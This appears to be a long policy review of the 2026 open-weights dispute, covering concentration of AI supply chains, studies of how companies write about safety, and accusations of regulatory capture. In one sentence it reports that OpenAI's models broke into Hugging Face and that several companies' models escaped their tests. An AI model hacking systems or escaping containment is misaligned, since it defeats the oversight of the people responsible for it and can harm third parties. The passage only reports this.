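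Zuckerberg partly accepts the worry about AI spreading widely. He thinks full access for everyone will be best for cybersecurity over time, but for biological risks he wants "more coordination between governments and other institutions" on responsible deployment. Effective coordination would presumably give some people less than full access.

He was more reluctant to limit access in a longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem. He suggests controlling physical materials and speeding up cures, and would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. But attackers in those decades had no capable AI to help them, so that record is weak evidence about a future in which everyone has one. Waiting for harmful examples is also risky, because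 the first could be a disaster if it involved a contagious pathogen.

The August essay shows that Zuckerberg does not want equal power for everyone. He writes that the defenders who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources, and expects them to run the same models with more computing power. A national government probably does have more computing power than a lone criminal, but a small hospital may have less than the gang attacking it. He also supports continued export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories. Billions of people would use superintelligence, but he wants the United States and its allies to lead in building it.

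Zuckerberg promises personal agents with a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users do. He also wants laboratories to help the police identify people who misuse AI, which a company cannot easily do if it cannot see their activity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues more generally that the makers of such a powerful system cannot offer all users open access and anonymity and still keep the public safe.

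Meta can also offer wide access without giving up control. Zuckerberg promises a free service, with extra computing sold by auction, and says Meta will resume releasing "some" open models. Someone who uses an agent through Meta's service depends on Meta, just as a user of Claude depends on Anthropic. The Bulletin points out that even an agent on the user's own machine may run under permissions that the vendor wrote and can change. Zuckerberg says that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases. But Meta is, in his words, "a founder-controlled company", so he has a large say in who those directors are.

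He is more convincing about secrecy. He writes that the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is an example. Giving independent examiners access to such models would provide a check on them with less risk than publishing the weights.

### One developer, one chip maker, three clouds

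In 2024 David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that talk of open AI can hide how much it depends on a few companies' computing power and infrastructure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has since measured this dependence with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

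| Layer | Largest share | Index | Roughly as concentrated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | 1,150 | 9 equal firms |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7 equal firms |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2 equal firms |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | 1 firm and a fringe |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1 firm and a fringe |
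| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 firm |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but the leading firm's 86 per cent share would alone add 7,396 points to it. The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and Longpre and colleagues had warned that its data overrepresent models that are hard to reach elsewhere. The data also leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

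If one firm trains a model on a single maker's chips and publishes the weights, and three cloud companies offer to run it, the release reduces concentration in the sale of that model. The cloud companies have to compete on price, and customers can switch between them without changing models. The developer can no longer raise the price for everyone or cut a customer off.

But all three clouds still buy from the same chip maker and will pass on much of any price increase. The signatories of the July letter claim that open weights also create competition among chip makers, which is plausible for running a model. AMD and Groq, which both signed, can adapt their chips to published weights, whereas the owner of a closed model decides which chips it runs on. But customers still depend on the developer and its chip supplier to train the next version, which the developer may decide not to publish.

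The effect on technical concentration is mixed. If one cloud fails, customers can move to the others as long as those have capacity, and the model remains available even if its developer goes bankrupt. However, a flaw in the weights affects customers of all three clouds, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. The chip supply also remains a single point of failure. Akimitsu argues that the greatest danger at such a point is often the loss of supply, because buyers cannot get an input at any price if nobody can deliver it. Existing chips would keep running the model for a while, but the clouds could not add more.

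Releasing a model's weights does least to reduce the concentration of political power. The developer can no longer forbid uses, which protects a dissident from a hostile company but also lets a police force adapt the model for surveillance. Organisations with data centres and private records can do much more with the weights than a person with a laptop. The public may also learn little about how the developer built the model. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

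Companies can also control AI through software outside the model's weights. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that power is shifting to the "agentic harness", the program that determines what a model can access, remember and do, and that the big laboratories are keeping it closed. It compares their customers to farmers who bought tractors but could not access the manufacturer's software.

The developer gave up some power by opening the model, so openness does make a difference. But concentration is hardest to break in chips and the machines that make them. Akimitsu thinks competition law cannot reach much of this concentration because the firms are abroad, and that governments would have to use export controls and industrial policy instead. The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. This would let more people train models, but much of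 the money spent on it would go to the same chip maker and cloud providers.

### Critics of both camps

Scott thinks the two sides of the dispute have more in common than they admit. Signatories of the open-weights letter want to spread AI through the economy, and signatories of the pacing petition want governments to manage its most advanced forms. He argues that together they would spread AI throughout society while leaving the strongest models and the data centres with a few companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the letter, while employees or executives of the same companies signed the petition. Neither group asks who should own AI, whether the public may refuse it, or what protection to give the workers who label data and review disturbing content.

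His criticism applies directly to political concentration, since being able to download a facial recognition system does little for someone it has misidentified. He also rightly accepts that released weights are dangerous because nobody can retrieve them, and that coordinated restraint may be necessary. His argument is weaker when he traces the two camps' thinking to ideologies such as transhumanism and eugenics. He grants that not every signatory shares these beliefs, and where an idea came from does not show whether a slowdown would prevent harm.

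State ownership is also an incomplete remedy, because a state that owned the best model could use it for the surveillance Scott fears. The AI Now Institute warns that American AI companies and the government are already consolidating power together. It cites the Trump administration's removal of Federal Trade Commission blog posts on AI, many of them about open-source AI and consumer protection. If the institute is right, citizens cannot assume that the state will restrain the companies.

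A month before the letter, Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez's *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* rejected the choice between the two camps and took both fears seriously. Companies that warn of danger may be sincere, but they know the most about it and could use it to limit competition. Open weights would counter the concentration of power, but nobody can enforce safeguards on them after release. Weaker open models would avoid that problem but leave power with the same companies.

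They propose new non-profit institutions that would do research at the frontier, train independent experts and advise policymakers. Trusted researchers would get secure access to the inside of companies' models under rules the companies do not control. The proposal's examples of arrangements between secrecy and full disclosure are patents, where an inventor publishes the method in return for temporary protection, and medicine, where a drug company cannot approve its own drug.

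Konwinski, whom they thank for comments, wants something similar, a research commons with frontier-scale computing. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods the companies overlook.

Such institutions would mainly reduce the political advantage that companies gain from being the only ones who understand their models. They would do little about chip supply or prices, and an adviser without legal powers could not stop a dangerous release. Asawa and Gonzalez also recognise that frontier laboratories began with similar aims, then added profit-making arms to pay for their research. To prevent a repeat, they want permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropists. Some of that money would come from the companies the institutions are supposed to examine, so the rules on who appoints the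 researchers and who can cut their funds would matter as much as the amount of funding.

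## What studies of company documents and policy filings have measured

A letter or a page of testimony shows how a company used a word once, and people tend to quote the striking examples. A few groups of researchers have instead collected many company texts or policy filings and examined them all in the same way.

### How three companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how the makers of popular chatbots present safety to the public. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for their market share. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and took the top 25 results from each site. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 updates such as blog posts, 28 opinion pieces, and nine help or research pages. The researchers read them using critical discourse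 analysis, which examines how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements look normal. Two of the researchers developed labels for recurring themes by coding samples separately and comparing the results, and one then applied the labels to every document.

The companies spread responsibility widely. OpenAI wanted policymakers and AI providers to govern AI jointly, Anthropic invited researchers and industry partners to help, and Google warned users against trusting a system too much. The companies were much less clear about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. Google, for instance, offered to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without making clear who would face consequences when something went wrong.

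This is probably right about the 75 documents, but it is hard to know whether the pattern is specific to AI companies, because De and colleagues did not compare their texts with those of another industry. Ladder manufacturers' websites don't usually offer to pay for injuries either. Saying that responsibility is shared can also be accurate. If a hospital installs a chatbot without checking its answers, the hospital is partly to blame for a wrong dose.

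De and colleagues also found that the companies welcomed regulation on certain conditions. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", with no burdens unrelated to the problem. Google advised governments to be cautious about liability because a bad framework might "even reduce safety". It also advised them to change the general law only after thorough research had shown that existing law fails. Opponents of SB 1047 asked for the same kind of proof in 2024.

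De and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of the word "surgical" as an example of resistance to regulatory constraints. That reading is too strong, because in the same document Anthropic urged governments to act promptly on AI policy. It said it wanted narrow rules because people might otherwise come to associate the regulation needed to prevent catastrophes with illogical burdens. De and colleagues have better evidence of resistance in Google's claim that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases. But Google made an exception for uses of AI that could transform society, where it thought leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic".

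The companies also described safety as never-ending work. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and cited this as a reason to release its systems gradually and learn from how people use them. De and colleagues think that stressing unpredictability gives companies some leeway when they fail. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. Such comparisons make the companies look responsible but can also support stricter rules, since an aircraft maker needs an outside authority's permission before its aircraft can carry passengers.

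De and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only what the companies published, that they left out smaller firms, and that another reader might interpret the same passages differently. The design has two other limits. Their broad idea of safety includes fair access, transparency and accountability, so a company that is vague about accountability falls short on safety by definition. They also took much of their evidence about Google, including its views on liability and self-regulation, from a single document, so it is unclear how typical those views are of the company.

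### Counting words at OpenAI

Seventy-five documents collected at one time cannot show whether a company's vocabulary changed. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, followed OpenAI from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. A program counted the words for 75 concepts in each year, treating variants such as "safe" and "safety" as one, and grouped phrases with similar meanings. The researchers then read the texts that mention ethics. On the website, four of the words appeared this often:

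| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The figures for "policy" show that word counts alone can mislead. OpenAI used the word about as often in 2017 as in 2024, but in 2017 it was mostly writing about reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. In that field, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action, and typical phrases were "policy gradient" and "train policy". By 2023 and 2024, OpenAI was writing about "usage policy" and "policy proposals". The change was innocent, since both senses were already standard and the company had moved on to other subjects.

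The use of "safety" changed more gradually. In the early years it appeared in a few phrases such as "concrete safety problem". The jump in 2019 partly reflects Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released for testing how programs learn without dangerous mistakes. Phrases from 2020 onward included "safety bounty" and "safety incident", and in 2023 and 2024 they increasingly referred to risk, governance and the company's own committees. By mid-2025 typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing". The word had come to refer more to procedures inside the company, which fits what De and colleagues found in their documents. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed its mind about which harms matter, because a safety test can check for insults or for help with a pathogen.

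The totals are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, and the company had far more to write about once ChatGPT had millions of users. Part of the rise from 64 mentions of "safety" to 687 may therefore come from OpenAI publishing more. Comparing words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2024, OpenAI used "safety" 98 times for each use of "ethics".

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment. They think this won over engineers, investors and partners but pushed aside questions of justice and the people those questions affect. They call the result ethics-washing, which means treating ethics as an asset to a company's reputation rather than a constraint on what it does.

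The word counts support only part of Wilfley and colleagues' account. OpenAI certainly preferred to write about safety, but the counts don't show that it "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary". It had rarely used that vocabulary in the first place, and it used the word "ethics" more often in 2024 than in any earlier year, though still only seven times. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer who had previously been chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber. A company that almost never mentions ethics is also an odd example of ethics-washing, unless talking about "safety" now helps its reputation in the same way, which word counts cannot establish.

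By July 2025, OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. Some of the other 45 may still discuss ethical subjects such as bias.

OpenAI also wrote differently for different readers. Only 16 of the 424 website articles mentioned ethics in any form, compared with 31 of the 180 research publications that Wilfley and colleagues checked. Two of the three publications that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside the company. Researchers who want to know what a company means by a word therefore need to look beyond its website, for example at filings written for officials.

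### What commenters cite to regulators

When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for views, it opens a public file called a docket, where anyone may comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what evidence these comments contain and how it varies with the commenter. They found 40 dockets from ten federal agencies that strongly concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, which reduced the total from 13,698 comments to 2,664.

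A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers checked its output against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand. It had found 81 to 90 per cent of the items, depending on the type, and about four in five of the items it returned were correct. They sorted the resulting 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and more than half were websites.

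Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. In the model, a typical business comment cited about 32 government resources, 17 research articles and six legal sources for every 100 websites. Trade associations cited roughly three times as many legal sources as businesses, and also cited more government resources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

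#### Are companies flooding regulators with information?

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation to serve the regulated industry. In one form, called "information capture", a company sends an agency so much technical material that officials struggle to check it and opponents cannot afford to answer it. If AI companies did this through public comments, they would probably cite more sources than other commenters, and more technical ones. Tran and colleagues found the opposite, and concluded that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

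The researchers are right to limit their conclusion to comments, since companies also influence policy through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. But their measurements are weaker evidence about flooding than they first appear. A company can fill forty pages with its own engineering data and cite nothing. Comparing comments of equal length also removes one of the most obvious signs of flooding, that some commenters write much more than others. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, such as appended reports, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Counting trade associations separately from the firms that pay for them makes industry's contribution look smaller.

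The study's "business" category is so broad that it would include both an animation studio that fears AI will take its customers and a laboratory that sells AI. The study therefore gives a fair picture of how companies in general write to regulators about AI, but provides little information about the few developers people usually mean when they talk about capture.

Tran and colleagues add that citing so little evidence conflicts with companies' own calls for "evidence-based policymaking". The criticism is fair when a company makes factual claims in its comment, but not when it only argues, as opponents of SB 1047 did, that those who want a restriction bear the burden of proof.

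Citations also do not seem to decide whom an administration listens to. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the topics in letters about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and compared them with the plan's topics. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while the plan reflected mainly the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development. This does not prove that the companies' letters shaped the plan, because the administration had announced its aim of American dominance in AI before it asked for comments.

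#### Preprints and self-citation

Preprints, which are papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them for a journal or conference, made up 41.9 per cent of the citations to research articles. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers allowed for comment length and for organisations that had commented several times. Preprints are normal in AI research, where waiting for publication would often mean giving officials outdated results. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, 401 of which later passed peer review.

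Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited work by their own organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8 per cent of all such citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Any concern regulators have about commenters who mainly supply their own evidence therefore applies more to particular organisations in several sectors than to industry as a whole.

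When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of the citations were to preprints, compared with 48.6 per cent for civil society organisations and 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints, and Tran and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. They also write that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but this is inconsistent with their own figures, in which businesses cited themselves in 15.6 per cent of their research citations and universities did so in 40.3 per cent.

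The larger problem is that Tran and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not record which policies each comment supported. They call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups drew on many kinds of sources, which in the researchers' view leaves officials with more options. The term comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who contrasted honest brokers with "issue advocates" who try to narrow the choice to the policy they favour. But a campaign group can cite court rulings, newspapers and journal articles in a single comment and use all of them to argue for the same ban. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell what effect the citations had on regulators. One of their main statistical models lists only 26 dockets, although they collected 40.

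Results from consultation comments depend on who chooses to submit them. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied significantly with how each government asked for views.

### Openness in the filings of 2025

De and colleagues studied three companies that mainly sell closed models, and Wilfley and colleagues studied one of them. Both stopped collecting data in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and a year before the dispute over Kimi K3. Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, which puts Nvidia and Anthropic in the same category. So none of the three studies compares what supporters of open and closed models mean by safety.

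The closest comparison is *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which used a language model to sort the 10,068 responses to the White House's request for comments on the AI Action Plan. The model assigned each response up to two of six "worldviews", including "Open AI Innovator", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". In a trial, two language models chose the same worldview about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also read 45 responses closely, including those of 16 large technology companies.

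They found that these companies disagreed about open weights. IBM argued that open weights would bring "new technical breakthroughs that increase safety" and that more people would find and fix faults. Meta argued for openness on similar grounds, and added that export controls on open weights would help China. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed a false one and wanted both. The companies took very similar positions in July 2026.

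Carvão and colleagues also group Amazon with Anthropic as companies that saw openness as a weakness. The sentence they quote as evidence is about how AI can help cyber defence and does not mention openness. Amazon later signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. It may have changed its mind, but the quotation is not enough to show that it ever saw openness as a weakness.

The sorting could not have shown what each side meant by safety, because the categories already assumed a definition. The instructions to the language model defined a Safety Advocate as someone who gives priority to "long-term and catastrophic risks", which is close to the narrow sense that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise. A company that wrote that openness makes software safer would probably count as an Open AI Innovator. Carvão and colleagues report that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry,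 with Anthropic a notable exception, but this result depends partly on the definition. The instructions also listed the phrase "safety act for AI" as a sign of a National Security Hawk. The investment firm True Ventures had proposed a law of that name to limit companies' liability.

Their close reading found a clearer difference between industry and campaign groups. Companies mostly treated safety as a technical property that standards and voluntary tests could secure. Campaign groups linked it to fairness, public oversight and legal remedies for people whom AI had harmed, and asked whom a system would be safe for. This matches the disagreement among researchers between narrow and broad definitions. Because the study's researchers selected the 45 responses themselves, the finding shows that both views exist but not how common each is.

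*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring laws and policy proposals by how strongly they emphasise different goals. It treats "safety & security" as one goal and national security as another. That may suit legislators comparing bills, but researchers could not use the combined score to tell whether a company's proposal was about accidents or about protecting its model from theft.

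Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the two camps since, although there is plenty of material for one. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) reports that the US government received 332 comments when it asked in February 2024 about the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The July 2026 letter is less useful for a comparison because its signatories all had to accept the same wording.

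## Whether safety arguments follow business interests

Even a systematic comparison of the two camps' wording would not show why they hold their positions. Each accuses the other of presenting a commercial interest as concern for the public, and the charge is often regulatory capture.

### What capture is and what would prove it

The best-known version of this idea is in the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. A state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, help it fix prices, or suppress or encourage products that replace or accompany its own. The regulator of American airlines, for example, had not allowed a new trunk airline since 1938. Butter producers, Stigler wrote, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

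Open models compete with the products of companies that sell closed models, but they can increase demand for a chip maker's products, because everyone who downloads an open model needs hardware to run it.

Stigler's theory helps identify who would gain from a rule, but the fact that an industry gains does not prove capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned against this inference. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), he and David Moss reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, directs regulation away from the public interest. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. In earlier work on drug approval, Carpenter showed that a regulator that cared only about patients could still treat established companies more favorably than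 newcomers because it knows them better. Similarly, an AI evaluator that has already tested ten of a company's models will probably test the eleventh faster than a newcomer's first.

In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how sincere and self-interested groups can back the same rule. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who did not need to say anything, gained a day each week without legal competition.

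Whether the Sunday law is a good one does not depend on the Baptists' sincerity or the bootleggers' profits. Supporters' interests are easier to see in the details of a rule. In the 1970s, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported requiring new power stations to clean their smoke with scrubbers. The requirement applied even to stations that burned cleaner coal, which protected the high-sulphur producers from competition.

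In AI, one company can play both parts. Anthropic's leaders may truly fear an engineered pandemic and also gain from a rule against it.

### Safety work as a way to steer regulation

Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use safety techniques, as well as lobbying, to change the law, by turning regulators' attention to voluntary standards that the industry controls. They discuss three such techniques and compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to stop a larger one. Their argument builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's study of how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to escape copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, which companies mostly do by lobbying.

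In 2021, Google asked European legislators to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that such software was important to innovation. The final act exempts free and open-source systems, except for high-risk and certain other uses. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for similar exemptions in California's SB 1047. There is no settled definition of an open-source model, so a company can claim the label, and perhaps the exemption, without publishing its training data.

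Companies describe their safety evaluations as rigorous when they present their voluntary frameworks, and as "nascent" when they argue against binding rules. That immaturity then justifies more research, some of it funded by the companies, and the research makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific. Yew and Judge compare this to credit rating agencies that earned fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

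Some companies align models by training them on feedback from other models, and advertise how little human work this takes. Yew and Judge worry that this hides the people who still label and check data, and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. They note that European Parliament documents describe one such method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as if it "ensures" that a model follows its rules.

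Yew and Judge describe a second use for these techniques, but do not claim that they fail to protect people. The evidence for this second use is strongest for open releases, where a company asked for an exemption and legislators granted one, though volunteer programmers wanted it too. It is weakest for alignment, where the documents show officials repeating a company's language but no law that became weaker as a result.

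Later events complicate their account of evaluations. Illinois now requires a yearly outside audit of whether AI developers follow their own safety guidelines, as Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. A voluntary framework can therefore delay a binding rule or become its first draft, though in the second case the companies have still written the draft.

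### David Sacks's case against the closed labs

The best-known accusation came on 14 October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He repeated the charge in July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, and widened it to OpenAI in September. Put together, his statements rest on four premises:

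1. The labs exaggerate the dangers of AI.
2. Their warnings are the main reason why states pass AI laws.
3. The resulting restrictions hurt start-ups and open-model developers.
4. The labs want this result.

#### Do the labs exaggerate?

In September 2026 Sacks called the fear of AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and several companies had reported models escaping from their tests, so warnings about hacking were not exaggerated. Warnings about pandemics and loss of control could more easily be exaggerated, because nobody can check those predictions against past cases.

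Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at whether talk of human extinction serves AI companies. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in AI investment, which ChatGPT explains more simply. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening legislators is a risky way to escape regulation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so he also has an interest in the question.

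However, they were answering critics who think companies talk about extinction to distract from present harms and avoid regulation. Sacks accuses the labs of wanting regulation, and a company that wants regulation has no reason to fear alarming legislators.

#### Do their warnings produce the laws?

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks had a point about Anthropic's influence, since it was the only major lab to back California's SB 53, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

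But Sacks made a much bigger claim when he called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation. Anthropic had declined to support SB 1047 in its original form. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) also mentions the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic and many other organisations opposed. The US Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, and one company is unlikely to have persuaded nearly every senator.

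#### Whom do the restrictions hurt?

Amodei's best reply concerns SB 53. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and he says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. A company that wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

Sacks made a better argument in July 2026. On the *All-In* podcast, he said that branding Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati. Both had further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on their own data. A revenue exemption would not help such companies, because they stand to lose the model itself.

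Amodei opposes a ban on using these models, but he wants the government to deter large-scale distillation. Whether that would hurt American start-ups depends on the measure. A penalty on Moonshot for using false accounts need not affect anyone who has already downloaded the weights. But a sanction that made it risky to use Moonshot's work would hurt start-ups, as Sacks fears.

#### Do the labs want this?

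Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them "makes no sense". This is a convincing reason for Anthropic to want many start-ups. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want few free alternatives to Claude, because start-ups that build on Kimi instead do not pay Anthropic. Amodei did not address this.

He also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, which cost it revenue. Axios reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Accepting such losses is better evidence of conviction than any statement, but only on the issue involved, since a company can be sincere about weapons and still oppose open weights out of self-interest.

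#### Slowing down without a waiver

In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would override product liability, because he thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. Constantin (2026) reports this in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, and adds that European law was to apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December.

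The labs' request for a waiver has a legal basis. Competitors who agree to restrict their output risk breaking antitrust law, and good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that forbade members to compete on price, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. Sacks could also cite this case to support his position, since the rule protected the engineers' fees.

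Liability is weakest as a deterrent in the worst cases, which was also a flaw in Anthropic's own 2024 proposals.

### The same accusation against chip makers, clouds and investors

The four premises apply just as well to Nvidia and its allies. One could say that they play down the danger of open weights, that their letter led officials to drop restrictions, that the public bears the added risk, and that they want this because it sells chips. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for an industry's use of its influence to weaken or prevent regulation.

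The list of signatories that Microsoft published includes the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq and SambaNova; the computing providers Amazon, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Crusoe; and the investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Y Combinator. Several signatories would profit from the wider access to computing that the letter requests. This fits Stigler's argument that industries seek state support for products that complement their own.

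The evidence of influence here is also better than what Sacks had in 2025. After the outcry led by the letter, the administration shelved the harsher measures against Chinese models.

Even so, this does not prove capture. An accuser would still have to show that the public interest required those measures. Amodei, who disagreed with the signatories on much else, thought a ban on Chinese models would do nothing about misuse. If he is right, the chip makers and the public had the same interest on that point.

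Sacks and his critics have interests of their own. Sacks made his career investing in start-ups. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks in 2025, has said that Greylock, the investment firm where he is a partner, has put money into Anthropic.

### How well income predicts positions

Axios observed during the July dispute that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, and concluded that the industry was dividing along economic lines. A fair test of this requires predicting a company's position from its sources of income before looking at what it did.

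| Who decided what | What income suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, cloud companies and start-up investors on the July letter | Sign | Many signed |
| Anthropic on the July letter | Refuse | Refused |
| OpenAI on the July letter | Refuse | Signed |
| Google on the July letter | Unclear, since it sells closed models and cloud computing | Signed |
| Amazon on the July letter | Unclear, since it sells cloud computing and owns part of Anthropic | Signed |
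| OpenAI and Anthropic on Massachusetts' AI rules | Take the same side | Took opposite sides |
| Employees of frontier labs on a slowdown | Few sign | 1,324 signed |

How a company makes money predicts its positions when it has one main interest, as Nvidia does. It is a much worse predictor for companies that sell AI models, whose safety arguments people most want to assess.

#### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

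OpenAI's signature is easy to explain in hindsight. The company had a small line of open-weight models, and the letter allowed for pre-release testing and action against unlawful distillation. OpenAI could publicly support the letter while privately pressing for limits on Chinese rivals, as the *New York Times* reported. Signing also left Anthropic alone in defending what Axios called the business model that all three companies depend on.

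But if OpenAI had refused to sign, people would have said that it was protecting its market as a seller of closed models. An explanation that fits either choice can't predict which one a company will make. Signing a general text requires little of a company, so a signature is weak evidence of what it will ask for when officials draft a rule.

Google's and Amazon's signatures are even weaker evidence of motive because both companies had interests on each side. Amazon and Anthropic took different positions even though Amazon had a stake in Anthropic.

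#### The Massachusetts bills

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers. Yet in April they backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI disasters, according to Munis (2026), and they later split again in Massachusetts.

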